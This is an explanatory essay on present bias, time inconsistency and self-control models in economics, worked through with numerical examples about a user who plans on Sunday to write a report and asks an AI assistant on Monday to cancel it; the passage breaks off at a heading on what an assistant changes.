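# Which Self an AI Assistant Serves: Present Bias, Divided Selves and Requests Made in the Moment

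## When a person's plan and a person's request disagree

People often decide in advance to do something worthwhile and then, when the moment arrives, want to do something easier. Economists call it time inconsistency when a person's ranking of two options available at different times reverses once the earlier one arrives, even though the person has learned nothing new. This is now a practical issue for AI assistants, which keep calendars, draft documents and send messages on people's behalf, because a person can ask the same assistant for help with a plan one day and for help dropping it the next.

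Suppose a user tells their assistant on Sunday that they will finish a report on Monday evening, and asks it to keep the evening free. On Monday evening, they instead ask the assistant to take the report off the calendar and tell the colleague who is waiting for it that nothing will come. The deadline has not moved, and no emergency has come up.

### Two instructions from one person

The assistant here has two conflicting instructions. The usual way to resolve such a conflict is to check who gave each one. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from the developer who built the application, then those from the user. That ranking doesn't resolve the conflict over the report, because both messages come from the user. OpenAI also had a rule that an instruction in a later message supersedes a conflicting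 one at the same level, so the assistant would follow Monday's request.

Following the latest request is a sensible rule for most conversations, because a later message usually corrects an earlier one. Somebody who asks for a blue chart and then for a red one wants a red one. But Monday's message could be either a correction or a lapse, so the rule doesn't settle which request to follow.

OpenAI replaced that version on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. The company's current models do not yet fully reflect the new text, according to a CNA news report of the same day, *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the passage closest to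 the report case, which says that a model should consider how a user might see things after more thought. The user might, for example, recognise that the harder choice better serves their "deeper commitments". The model may raise this, but it may not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. Mowshowitz interprets this to mean that the AI should warn people and then let them go ahead.

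That guidance suits an assistant that is guessing what somebody would want on reflection. In the report case there is less to guess, because the user made a decision on Sunday and told the assistant about it. Clearly the assistant should remind the user of that decision on Monday evening. But if the user then repeats the request, the assistant faces two decisions that the user really made, and a warning against inventing decisions does not settle which one to follow.

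### Three ways to discount the future

The economics of discounting explains how one person can make both decisions without being confused about the facts. Discounting means giving a cost or benefit less weight because it comes later.

The standard model, exponential discounting, multiplies a cost or benefit by the same factor, delta (δ), for every period of delay, so something worth u in t periods' time counts now as δ^t × u. Crawford (2014) points out in *Now or Later?*, a talk at Oxford on procrastination, that under this model anyone who prefers 10 units of satisfaction now to 15 next week must also prefer 10 units in 25 weeks to 15 in 26. The relative weight of two dates depends only on the gap between them, not on when the person compares them, so a plan that looked best in advance still looks best on the day.

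Hyperbolic discounting is steep over short delays and shallow over long ones. A common form is V = A/(1 + kD), where V is the present value of an amount A received after a delay D, and k measures how steeply the person discounts. An extra day's wait lowers the value noticeably if the reward is available now, but hardly at all if it is two months away.

The beta-delta model gets a similar effect with less algebra. Everything after the present takes one extra multiplication by beta (β):

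U = u_now + β × (δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

With β = 1, this reduces to exponential discounting. With β below 1, the person has present bias, meaning they give extra weight to what happens now, beyond any steady discounting of the future. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) adopted this form from earlier work by Phelps and Pollak and by Laibson, and much of the later literature has used it.

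O'Donoghue and Rabin's opening example shows how the three models differ. A person must do either seven hours of an unpleasant job on 1 April or eight hours on 15 April. They suggest that virtually everyone would choose the seven hours if asked on 1 February, but that most people would put the job off if asked on the morning of 1 April. They offer this as casual observation, not as an experimental result. The table shows the weight the person gives each option on both dates, using illustrative parameter values. The person picks the option with the lower number.

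| Discounting | On 1 February: 7 hours on 1 April | On 1 February: 8 hours on 15 April | On 1 April: 7 hours today | On 1 April: 8 hours on 15 April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (δ = 0.995 a day) | 5.21 | 5.55 | 7.00 | 7.46 |
| Hyperbolic (k = 0.02 a day) | 3.21 | 3.25 | 7.00 | 6.25 |
| Beta-delta (β = 0.7, δ = 1) | 4.90 | 5.60 | 7.00 | 5.60 |

The exponential discounter chooses 1 April both times. The other two choose it in February but not in April. With these numbers, the hyperbolic discounter already prefers the later date from mid-February, while the beta-delta discounter keeps to the plan until the morning of the work, when the seven hours are no longer in the future. The beta-delta model therefore predicts more precisely when people waver, and it is easier to calculate with, which is the main reason for using it below.

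### The report, worked through

Suppose the report takes 6 units of effort on Monday and brings 8 units of benefit on Tuesday, and the user can write it only on Monday. Set δ = 1, so there is no steady discounting, and β = 0.7.

On Sunday the effort and the benefit are both in the future, so β shrinks both. The report is worth 0.7 × (8 − 6) = 1.4, so the user plans to write it. On Monday the effort is immediate and counts in full, while the benefit is still a day away. The report is now worth −6 + 0.7 × 8 = −0.4, so the user drops it. The effort and benefit are still 6 and 8, and the user has learned nothing new about the report and made no arithmetic mistake on either day.

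In advance, this user plans to do any task whose benefit exceeds the effort. On the day, they do it only if β times the benefit exceeds the effort. They therefore abandon the plan when β is below the ratio of effort to benefit, which here is 6/8, or 0.75. A user with β = 0.8 would still write the report, but by a small margin (−6 + 6.4 = 0.4). The original user would also write it if the assistant drafted an outline that reduced the effort to 5.5, and then the plan and the request would not conflict.

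The values for effort and benefit come from an exercise example that Crawford traces to Akerlof and to O'Donoghue and Rabin. With β at one half, the person in the example declines to exercise today, would gladly agree to exercise tomorrow, and declines again when tomorrow comes.

A user who is merely impatient can make the same request. If that user has β = 1 and a low δ of 0.7, on Monday they value the report at −6 + 0.7 × 8 = −0.4, the same as the first user. But on Sunday they valued it at 0.7 × (−0.4) = −0.28, so they never planned to write it, and their Monday request doesn't conflict with any plan. An assistant that sees only the request can't tell the two users apart, and it would be a mistake to call every preference for an easy evening "present bias".

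Present bias can also make someone abandon a task halfway. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) models tasks as paths through a network of steps. In one example, a project's first step takes 1 unit of effort, the second takes 4, and finishing brings a reward of 7. A person with β = 0.5, who counts future effort and rewards at half their value, begins because the total effort seems to be 1 + 2 = 3 and the reward 3.5. After the first step, the remaining effort is immediate and counts as the full 4, while the reward still counts as 3.5, so they quit. They are worse off than if they had never begun, because they put in effort and got no reward.

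### Users who see it coming and users who don't

What the user said on Sunday depends on whether they foresaw their own present bias on Monday. Sophisticated people foresee their future present bias, while naive people do not. The two can have the same β and the same δ and still behave differently, because they reason differently about the future. *Sophisticated present bias*, a chapter of Jason Collins's online textbook on behavioural economics, describes the naive person as reasoning forwards from today, confident of sticking to the plan, and the sophisticated person as starting from the last date and working back.

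One of the chapter's examples is a library fine. The borrower can pay $10 today, $15 next week or $25 the week after, and has β = 0.5 and δ = 1. To a naive borrower today, these look like costs of $10, $7.50 and $12.50, so they plan to pay next week. When next week comes, the $15 feels like the full $15 and the $25 feels like $12.50, so they put it off again and end up paying $25. A sophisticated borrower realizes today that they won't pay next week. They compare $10 now with $25 in two weeks, which feels like $12.50, and pay the $10.

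If the report could wait, a naive user might never get round to it. Kleinberg and Oren retell the economist George Akerlof's story of having a package to post and resolving each day to post it the next. In their version, the sender multiplies the effort of anything due today by a factor b = 1/β, and puts the job off whenever (b − 1) times the effort exceeds the loss from one more day's delay. If a report takes 6 units of effort and the user has β = 0.7, they would put it off every evening as long as each day's delay loses them less than about 2.6 units. They would continue until a deadline prevented further delay, sincerely promising each time to start tomorrow.

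Foresight does not always help. In the original report case, which has only one evening, users end up without a report whether or not they foresee giving in, unless something holds them to the plan. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that foresight can even make matters worse when the pleasure comes first and the harm later, because people who know they will eventually give in see less point in resisting now.

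The same Sunday message can therefore mean different things to the assistant, depending on which kind of user sends it. From a naive user, "I'll finish it on Monday evening" is a sincere but wrong forecast. A sophisticated user could not honestly make that forecast. If they still ask the assistant to keep the evening free, they most likely want it to hold them to the plan through a commitment device, an arrangement made in advance that removes, delays or penalises a choice one expects to be tempted by. O'Donoghue and Rabin think real people are partly naive and partly sophisticated, because they pay for alcohol clinics and savings clubs, which only makes sense if they expect temptation, but also keep predicting that tomorrow they will have the willpower they lacked today.

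### Other reasons for a changed request

Present bias is one of four reasons Monday's request might differ from Sunday's, and the other three give an assistant much less cause to hesitate.

The user may have new information. Suppose they learn on Monday that the client reads only the summary page, so the full report is worth 3, not 8. A perfectly consistent person would drop the report too. Crawford points out that new information can change what a time-consistent planner does, but not how they rank complete plans, which specify what to do for each thing they might learn. In this example, the best plan on both days was to write the report unless it turned out that the client wouldn't read it.

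The situation may have changed. Kleinberg and Oren mention someone who joins a gym and then breaks a leg. In the report example, a child might fall ill on Monday afternoon, raising the cost of an evening's work from 6 to 12. Here too, the Sunday plan had an unspoken exception that covers Monday's request.

Or the user may have changed their mind. They wanted the report because it would help them towards a promotion, and over the course of Monday they have come to think they don't want the promotion. The 8 has shrunk because what the user cares about has changed, even though the facts about the evening are the same.

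An assistant could distinguish a change of mind from present bias by asking whether the user would want to write an identical report next Monday. A present-biased user says yes, since that effort is still in the future, while a user who has given up on the promotion says no. The question is less useful for the parent with the sick child, who would also say yes, so the assistant would have to ask what had happened today.

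The assistant could ask whether the user's situation has changed, but the answer might not settle much. In Akerlof's story, nothing about the package had changed, yet each morning other things seemed more crucial than posting it. Present bias can look like a change of situation to the person who has it. A tired user on Monday evening may sincerely report that the work has become harder than they expected, and they may be right.

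The direction in which people change their plans is some evidence of present bias. Crawford observes that people often resolve to quit smoking next month or to start saving later, but seldom plan to watch more television next year. If people broke most plans because they had learned something new, they should switch to hard work about as often as to rest. This is not proof, because someone who always underestimates how long reports take would also abandon plans in only one direction, even without present bias.

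Even if the assistant could rule out the innocent explanations and knew that this user had a β of 0.7, it would know why the two messages differ but still need a reason to act on one of them. O'Donoghue and Rabin concede that welfare comparisons for such a person are "in principle problematic", because a change in behaviour may leave the person better off as judged on Sunday and worse off as judged on Monday. In most situations they find it natural to take the long-run view, which is Sunday's. Crawford reports that most behavioural economists agree, but that a libertarian minority thinks it wrong to deny the rights of the present self. Crawford also says that "it was economists who got to define 'bias' here". The user who wants the evening off is the same person who wanted the report. Should an assistant act on the plan, on the request, or on some other ground?

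## Two selves at once: planner, doer and temptation

In the beta-delta model, Sunday's user disagrees with Monday's user, but neither of them struggles. A user with β = 0.8 writes the report on Monday simply because writing comes out slightly ahead. But anyone who has worked through an evening they wanted off remembers wanting to stop and finding it hard to keep going. Some economists have built models in which the conflict happens within a single moment. In these models, an assistant can change more than which of the two messages it obeys.

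### A planner and a series of doers

Thaler and Shefrin (1981), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, treat a person as a small organisation. A planner cares about every period of the person's life, but in each period a doer controls the spending and cares only about the present. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017), in its background paper on Thaler's Nobel prize, says the self-control problem stops people from carrying out their best plans even if they can work out what those plans are.

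In an earlier working paper of the same title, Shefrin and Thaler (1978) describe how the planner can control the doers. Left alone, the first doer borrows against all the person's future income and spends everything. The planner can prevent this with a rule that limits the doer's options, such as a ban on borrowing or an annuity that pays a fixed sum each period. Alternatively, the planner can leave the doer free to choose but change the doer's incentives, for example through guilt. Guilt makes the doer stop spending sooner, but it also makes what the doer buys less enjoyable. The planner therefore adds guilt only until a little more would hurt today's doer as much as it would help the later ones.

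A strict rule can control the doer without guilt, but it works badly when an exception is warranted. Shefrin and Thaler compare the planner to a bank owner who used to interview every loan applicant herself. Once she hires a loan officer who has no stake in the profits, she may do better by requiring the officer to follow a credit-scoring formula, even if the officer judges applicants as well as she does. She loses the information interviews would have provided, but the officer has fewer chances to be careless or to lend to friends.

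An assistant could help with either method. On Sunday, the user might set a rule that the assistant will take the report off the calendar only for a few listed reasons. Shefrin and Thaler recommend simple rules with few, clearly defined exceptions, because a rule loses most of its value if the doer has to decide whether it applies. The list could therefore include "a child is ill" but not "I'm too tired." The assistant could instead change the incentives by telling the colleague to expect a draft at nine on Monday evening. Shefrin and Thaler give a similar example of an academic who agrees to speak at a conference so that failing to write the paper will have an immediate penalty.

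The model judges a person's welfare by the planner's preferences, which Shefrin and Thaler admit requires an extra assumption. Someone who knows that they prefer fish at three in the afternoon and meat at dinner time has no reason to buy fish, unless the afternoon preference is in some sense the right one. A diner who knows that they always order too much when hungry does have a reason to phone the order in early. The model fits the second diner, who agrees that the hungry order is a mistake. Whether planners should have this authority in general is disputed.

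The early evidence for the model was thin. The model predicts that a compulsory pension will raise total saving, because people won't cut their other saving by the full amount. Shefrin and Thaler cite one survey analysis in which pension members saved more outside their pensions than other people did, and a reanalysis that found no clear effect in either direction. Both results fit the prediction, but people who like saving may choose employers who offer pensions, which could also explain the results.

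### The price of self-control

Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, put an explicit price on restraint. In each period, a long-run self first decides how much self-control to exert, which changes what a short-run self wants but uses up some utility. The short-run self then acts. Both selves have the same tastes about the present, but only the long-run self cares about the future. In the simplest version, the cost depends on how much immediate satisfaction the person gives up, multiplied by a number gamma (γ):

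control cost = γ × (best immediate utility available − immediate utility of the option chosen)

In the report example, the evening off has an immediate utility of 0 and writing has −6, so writing takes 6γ units of self-control on top of the 6 units of effort. The benefit is still 8. With γ = 0.2, the total for writing is 8 − 6 − 1.2 = 0.8, so the user writes the report. With γ = 0.4, the total is 8 − 6 − 2.4 = −0.4, so the user takes the evening off.

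This user writes the report whenever the benefit exceeds (1 + γ) times the effort, as would a beta-delta user with β = 1/(1 + γ). Fudenberg and Levine find the same equivalence in one of their examples. We therefore can't tell from Monday's request which model is right. The models differ on how much a user who does write the report would gain if the evening off became impossible. A beta-delta user who expects to write it gains nothing, while a dual-self user with γ = 0.2 gains 1.2 because there is no longer anything to resist.

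People can also avoid the effort of self-control by deciding somewhere else. Fudenberg and Levine imagine a person who visits a bank, where there is nothing to buy, and later a nightclub. At the bank the short-run self doesn't mind how much cash they withdraw, so the long-run self can set the amount without effort. At the nightclub the short-run self spends all of it, as the long-run self intended. If the person could spend their whole wealth at the nightclub, they would save less, because each extra bit saved would take more self-control. In a version of the model where satisfaction rises with the logarithm of spending, they would then save a share δ/(1 + γ(1 − δ)) of their wealth each period. With δ = 0.9 and γ = 2, that is 75 per cent, compared with 90 per cent if they decide at the bank.

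Sunday afternoon corresponds to the bank and Monday evening to the nightclub, so an assistant should ask about Monday's work on Sunday. Drafting an outline helps in this model too, because it lowers both the effort and the control cost. Fudenberg and Levine also cite experiments in which people found temptation harder to resist when they had more to keep in mind, so dealing with the user's other messages that evening might also help.

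Fudenberg and Levine judge welfare by the long-run self's utility. They think this standard is the obvious one in their model because the long-run self shares the short-run self's tastes and also looks after every future short-run self. They find the choice of standard less obvious in the beta-delta model, where successive selves play against one another.

The standard dual-self model's exact numerical predictions depend on how the modeller divides up time. Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in *Timing and Self-Control*, found the model far too sensitive to when decisions happen, and even to extra periods in which nobody acts. The problem goes away if the short-run self looks ahead a little.

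### One person choosing between menus

In an essay for Chicago Booth, Thaler uses the planner and the doer to explain why his dinner guests were happy when he took away a bowl of cashews, even though they could have just stopped eating. *Unfinished business* (2020) names temptation as one of the things the 1981 planner-doer model left out. In *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001), Gul and Pesendorfer build their model around temptation, without a second self.

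Their person has a single set of preferences, but these are preferences over menus, meaning sets of options from which the person will choose later. Each option has a commitment utility u, which is its value when nothing else is available, and a temptation utility v, which measures how tempting it is. The value of a menu A is

W(A) = max(u + v) − max v

where each maximum is taken over the options on the menu. The person picks the option with the highest u + v. They then lose the v of the most tempting option on the menu, whether or not they picked it.

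Suppose a salad has u = 6 and v = 0, and a cake has u = 2 and v = 3.

| Menu | Choice | Highest u + v | Highest v | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {salad} | Salad | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| {salad, cake} | Salad (the cake scores 5) | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| {cake} | Cake | 5 | 3 | 2 |

With both on the menu, this person eats the salad but is 3 units worse off than if there were no cake. Hiding the cake helps them even though they would have resisted it, whereas in the beta-delta model hiding it helps only someone who would eat it. If the cake were more tempting, with v = 5, they would eat it (7 against 6), and the full menu would be worth 2, the same as the cake alone.

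This changes which kinds of help are worth giving. A fine for cancelling the report doesn't help a user who was never going to cancel, but removing the option spares them the effort of resisting it.

The formula assumes set betweenness, which means that someone who likes menu A at least as much as menu B must rank the combined menu somewhere between the two. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, argue that this is too restrictive. Someone who doesn't know whether they will crave something sweet or salty might prefer either a menu of broccoli and ice cream or a menu of broccoli and crisps to a menu with all three.

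Noor and Takeoka (2015) argue in *Menu-Dependent Self-Control* that a person's ability to resist temptation may depend on the menu of options. Fudenberg and Levine get a similar result when each further bit of restraint is harder than the last. In their example, a person picks broccoli when the only alternative is yogurt, but switches to yogurt when ice cream is added. An assistant can therefore change what a user does by listing an extra option, even if the user never picks that option.

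### Does it still matter which self to serve?

In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, a person's preferences don't change between Sunday and Monday. The person chooses a menu on Sunday and chooses from it on Monday. If the evening off is on Monday's menu and they ask for it, it is the best compromise available to them, so an assistant that agrees is not siding with one self against another.

If the user asks on Sunday, the assistant can still send Monday's reminder without a "cancel" button, which helps even a user who would not have pressed it. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, a person is "unambiguously better off" without a temptation they would rather have avoided, whereas in models with successive selves, removing an option is never a clear improvement, because the self who wanted it loses out.

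That conclusion depends on how the model treats the pleasure of giving in. When the person eats the cake, its v enters the formula once as a gain and once as a loss, so it cancels out and only u is left. Anyone who thinks satisfying a craving is a real benefit will object. The model has no second self to overrule, but it still gives authority to the earlier point of view, because it evaluates Monday evening using the person's ranking of menus on Sunday.

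### Testing the menu model

Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, looked for people who want to remove a temptation they expect to resist. Her 120 participants watched a number that changed every second and typed the latest number when prompted, earning $2 for each of five correct answers. The temptation was a strange personal story by someone else in the room. Anyone who read it gave up payment for one prompt.

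Before starting, the participants ranked three menus: no access to the story, guaranteed access, and a free choice during the task. Each had at least a 50% chance of getting the free choice, however they had ranked it. Toussaert could therefore observe people facing a temptation they had asked her to remove.

| Ranking of the menus | What it suggests | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| No story, then free choice, then story | Costly self-control, or occasional lapses | 35.8% |
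| No story first, the other two tied | Sophisticated present bias | 2.5% |
| No story and free choice tied, then story | No temptation | 9.2% |
| Free choice first | A wish to keep the option open | 34.2% |

If people had picked rankings at random, about 7.7 per cent would have given the first one. Toussaert also asked participants to give up small sums of money or work extra minutes for the menus they preferred. When she reclassified participants by whether they would do so, the share with the first ranking fell to 23.3 per cent, still about three times the random rate.

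Someone who expects to lapse now and then would also give the first ranking, so Toussaert asked people what they thought would happen. Of the 43 people who gave this ranking, only one guessed that a person with the same ranking would read the story. Of the 27 who then faced the free choice, one read it. People who were curious about the story would pay more to remove it than those who were not (20 cents on average against 7), but people who were less sure of resisting would not pay more. These results fit a wish to avoid the strain of resisting better than a fear of giving in.

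The evidence that resisting took effort is weaker. Of the participants without access to the story, 52 per cent got every prompt right, compared with 32 per cent of those who were free to read it. When Toussaert controlled for participants' preferences, the gap was about as large but only marginally significant.

The 2.5 per cent figure does not show that present bias is rare. A naive person with present bias would see no need to remove the story, and so would rank the menus like someone who felt no temptation. The experiment also took under two hours, in a laboratory with no other distractions. Toussaert thinks models of present bias may do better where people face more uncertainty and more chances to delay. An evening alone with a report is probably closer to those conditions.

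The results also don't support hiding temptations from everyone. Removing the story for all 120 participants would have given 43 people classed as self-control types their first choice, but denied it to the 41 who most wanted to decide for themselves. The second group halved when Toussaert took the payments into account, but an assistant would still do better to ask users what they prefer.

### Evidence that could separate the models

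Ordinary records of what people choose will not distinguish temptation models from time-inconsistent ones. Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, report that in finite settings their model can reproduce the behaviour of time-inconsistent models. To tell them apart, a researcher needs to measure which menus people prefer and what they expect to choose from them, as Toussaert did.

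The menu model is even harder to distinguish from the dual-self model. When the control cost is a fixed multiple of the satisfaction given up, Fudenberg and Levine's model satisfies Gul and Pesendorfer's assumptions. The models' predictions can differ when the control cost rises faster than the satisfaction given up. Suppose a researcher offers people a small chance of getting the dessert they pick, instead of the dessert itself. Gul and Pesendorfer's model predicts the same choices between fruit and cake as before. Fudenberg and Levine's model with the faster-rising cost predicts that more people will pick the fruit, because there is less temptation to resist.

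Finding two systems in a brain scan would not show that a person has two selves. Fudenberg and Levine cite a 2004 study by McClure, Laibson, Loewenstein and Cohen as evidence that impulsive and planned behaviour involve different areas of the brain. But they call their own model's fit to the brain "crude" and say the model could equally describe one self whose behaviour comes from two interacting subsystems. Different areas could just as well handle u and v in Gul and Pesendorfer's single person.

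## Successive selves and the bargains between them

Gul and Pesendorfer explain temptation with a single self. An older line of work treats a person as a series of selves, one for each day, who share a bank account but disagree about how to use it. No one has authority over all these selves, whereas in the planner-doer model a planner has authority over each day's new doer. Sunday's user and Monday's user are therefore separate players, and anything an assistant does for one affects the other.

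### From one plan to many players

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked when a person who repeatedly reconsiders a plan will still agree with it. His consumer has a fixed stock of goods to use up over time and gives each date a weight that depends on how far away it is. Strotz proved that the consumer will stick to the original plan only if those weights fall at a constant rate, as they do in exponential discounting. Otherwise, the consumer's preferences are generally time-inconsistent.

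A consumer who doesn't notice this overspends again and again. One who does can precommit with a commitment device. Strotz, for example, took his salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although this meant forgoing interest. The alternative, which he called consistent planning, is to choose the best plan among those one will actually follow. In the report case, a user who precommits on Sunday makes the report hard to cancel, while a user who plans consistently doesn't promise the colleague a report.

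Strotz thought people would precommit far more often if they were sure what they would want and be able to do later. Because they aren't sure, they will also pay to keep their options open.

He doubted that economics could establish which self should win. "The individual over time is an infinity of individuals," he wrote, so weighing their interests is as hard as weighing those of different people. He compared them to a family of brothers. Each year the eldest divides up the income from an estate, then dies and leaves the job to the next, who has different favourites, so it is not obvious what the family as a whole wants.

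Strotz tentatively suggested letting people bind themselves if the restriction began a couple of years later, because people judge well between two future dates when neither is close. The user on Sunday has a weaker claim to the same impartiality, since neither Monday's effort nor Tuesday's benefit falls on Sunday.

Phelps and Pollak (1968) first used the beta-delta formula for generations, each of which cares about its descendants but gives its own consumption extra weight. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, applied it to the successive selves of one person, each of whom controls spending for one period. Each self can keep savings as cash or in an illiquid asset that takes one period to sell. Today's self can limit tomorrow's spending by leaving tomorrow's self very little cash, but can't stop that self from spending tomorrow's wages.

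The delay between ordering a sale and getting the money protects the savings. The self who orders the sale won't be the one who spends the money, so present bias gives that self no reason to sell.

Laibson then let his consumers borrow instantly against their illiquid savings. Each self could now spend more, but could no longer restrain the selves that followed. He calculated that a consumer with β = 0.6 would need a one-off payment worth 9 per cent of output to accept the change, and a consumer with β = 0.8 would need 1.6 per cent. These figures leave out emergencies, when quick borrowing is valuable. His model also wrongly predicts that people empty their bank accounts every time they spend.

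An assistant that carries out requests within seconds can have the same effect as instant credit. Without the assistant, Monday's user would have to call the colleague and explain, and might decide that writing the report was easier.

The economist Thomas Schelling called the management of one's later selves "egonomics" in *Egonomics, or the Art of Self-Management* (1978). His examples include putting the alarm clock across the room and asking a friend to police one's smoking. The friend is the closer parallel to an AI assistant because, unlike the clock, a friend can be persuaded to relent.

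### When foresight backfires

O'Donoghue and Rabin use the example of a cinema to show how foresight can both help and harm. On four successive Saturdays, the cinema shows a mediocre film, a good one, a great one and a Johnny Depp film, worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to a viewer. In one version, the viewer must miss one film to write a report, and in the other, they have a coupon for just one film. Viewers with present bias have β = 0.5, and all viewers have δ = 1.

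| Person | Film missed to write the report | Film seen with the coupon |
|---|---|---|
| No present bias | Mediocre (3) | Johnny Depp (13) |
| Naive | Johnny Depp (13) | Great (8) |
| Sophisticated | Good (5) | Mediocre (3) |

The naive person puts the report off every week, because missing next week's better film always seems a smaller loss than missing today's. The sophisticated person works backwards and sees that they would put the report off again on the third Saturday. On the second Saturday, they are therefore choosing between missing the good film now, a loss of 5, and missing the Johnny Depp film later, which feels like a loss of 6.5, so they write the report that day.

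With the coupon, the same reasoning does harm. The sophisticated person knows that on the third Saturday they would see the great film rather than wait (8 against 6.5). On the second Saturday, they would therefore see the good film, at 5, rather than wait for the great one, which feels like 4. So on the first Saturday they use the coupon on the mediocre film, at 3, because waiting for the good one feels like 2.5.

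*Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) extends this contrast to tasks with any number of steps. When a task involves only costs, a sophisticated person never incurs more than 1/β times the lowest possible cost, while a naive person's cost can grow exponentially with the size of the task. When it involves only rewards, the naive person always collects at least a share β of the best available total, while the sophisticated person may collect almost none of it. These are worst cases, and both may do much better on ordinary tasks.

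An assistant that shows users how often they have given in makes them more sophisticated about their own self-control. That may lead someone to write a report sooner. But someone saving for a long trip might see a similar record, conclude that they will never hold out, and spend the money this weekend.

### One choice as a forecast of many

The person in the cinema example has one report to write or one coupon to use. Many real temptations recur, and the psychiatrist George Ainslie thinks this gives successive selves a way to cooperate. In *A Selectionist View of the Ego*, he argues that the most effective way to choose consistently is to see similar choices over time as something like a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by letting the other down, but both are worse off if both do it than if neither does. Similarly, each Monday's self would most like an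 evening off while every other Monday's self works, but if they all take the evening off, no reports get written.

Tonight's self can't force next Monday's self to work. But next Monday's self will remember whether tonight's report got written, and will use that to judge whether this is a person who writes reports on Mondays. If the answer seems to be no, next Monday's self has less reason to make an effort, since later selves will probably skip their reports too. Tonight's self can foresee this, so skipping one report looks like the start of skipping many, and the choice is between a whole series of reports and a series of evenings off.

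A personal rule such as "I write on Mondays" identifies a series of choices. The rule holds as long as each self expects the next one to keep it. Scott-Kakures (2002), reviewing Ainslie's *Breakdown of Will*, describes the will on Ainslie's account as a bargaining situation in which partly cooperating interests compete.

Hyperbolic discounting explains why thinking about the whole series of choices can change the decision. Suppose a person can have 4 now or 7 tomorrow, and will face the same choice once a week for five weeks. The values in the table are calculated as of the first day, using V = A/(1 + kD) with k = 1 per day.

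| Week | Smaller, sooner reward (4) | Larger, later reward (7) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 3.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Total | 5.09 | 5.25 |

If the person considers only the first week, they take the 4. If they decide for all five weeks together, they choose the larger rewards, because these are worth more to them now in every week except the first, and the small advantages together outweigh the first week's loss. This takes at least four weeks. With three, the smaller rewards are still worth more in total, 4.77 compared with 4.72.

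Exponential discounting can't produce this reversal. If δ is 0.5 a day, 4 now beats 7 tomorrow by 4 to 3.5. Both values in next week's pair shrink by the same factor, so their ratio is still 8 to 7, and adding more weeks never changes which side is ahead. In the beta-delta model with β = 0.5 and δ = 1, the first pair is worth 4 against 3.5 and the second 2 against 3.5, so over two weeks the later rewards come out ahead by 7 to 6.

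In the report example, writing tonight was worth −0.4 to Monday's user. Seen from tonight, writing a similar report next Monday is worth 1.4, the same value that writing tonight's report had on Sunday. If writing tonight raises the chance of writing next week's report by p, tonight's report is worth −0.4 + 1.4p. The user writes it if p is above about 0.29, even counting only one later report.

A sceptic could ask why skipping one report should make anyone skip the next, since a forecast is not a cause. In Ainslie's account it does so only by changing what the next self expects, so the rule depends on confidence and can fail if that confidence is lost. Laibson modelled repeated saving with no outside commitment and reports several stable patterns of behaviour, some better than others for every self. He treats this as a possible model of willpower, but says that predicting which pattern a person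 would settle into is an unsolved problem.

A known end date also weakens a rule. If the five-week series is only a resolution, the person takes the 4 in the third week, when just three pairs remain. Someone who foresees that has less reason to start, so a rule for "every Monday" is safer than one for "every Monday this month".

Experiments support the arithmetic. In *Making Choices in Anticipation of Similar Future Choices Can Increase Self-Control* (2001), Kirby and Guastello gave students a weekly choice, for five weeks, between a smaller sum of money immediately and a larger one later. The students chose the larger sums more often when they had to decide for all five weeks at once. In *Building Blocks of Self-Control* (2003), Ainslie and John Monterosso found a similar effect in rats, which chose larger, later servings of sugar water more often when one choice determined three servings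 in a row.

Rats presumably don't make resolutions, so the effect doesn't seem to require self-reflection. But in both experiments the researchers tied the choices together, so the later selves could not back out. A personal rule is harder to sustain because later selves remain free to break it.

### A reputation with oneself

Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, argue that people look to their past behaviour to learn what they are like because they remember what they did better than how it felt. People can't recall exactly how strong last month's temptation was, so they judge their willpower by whether they gave in. A lapse lowers their confidence in their willpower and makes later restraint harder.

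Suppose a user has a report to write every Monday. They think they are equally likely to be strong-willed, and write it nine times in ten, or weak-willed, and write it three times in ten. They therefore put their chance of writing next Monday's report at 60 per cent. If they write tonight's, their estimate rises to 75 per cent, and if they skip it, the estimate falls to 37.5 per cent. The numbers are illustrative, but they show how a single evening can change a person's view of themselves when they have little else to go on.

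A lapse does less damage when it has a good explanation. A user with a high fever would have skipped the report whether they were strong-willed or weak-willed, so skipping it reveals nothing about their willpower. Writing the report also reveals nothing about willpower if the user could not have cancelled. This helps explain why, in Bénabou and Tirole's model, people who were previously under external constraints can achieve less self-control.

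Self-reputation can also make rules too strict. Bénabou and Tirole say that excessively rigid rules can lead to miserliness, workaholism and anorexia, for example, and Ainslie also warns of compulsive side effects. In the report example, suppose the user's child is ill, so writing takes 12 units of effort. Tonight's report is now worth −12 + 0.7 × 8 = −6.4. But if the user believes that one exception would end the rule, and that they would then miss the next five reports, they expect to lose 5 × 1.4 = 7 by skipping tonight's. That is more than the 6.4 they lose by writing it, so they write it anyway.

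This is a bad decision if the belief is false. Even with no present bias, the report's drawbacks exceed its benefits by 4 units. A rule with a clear exception for a sick child would still have held after the evening off, because missing a report for that reason doesn't predict what the user will do on an ordinary Monday.

### What an assistant changes

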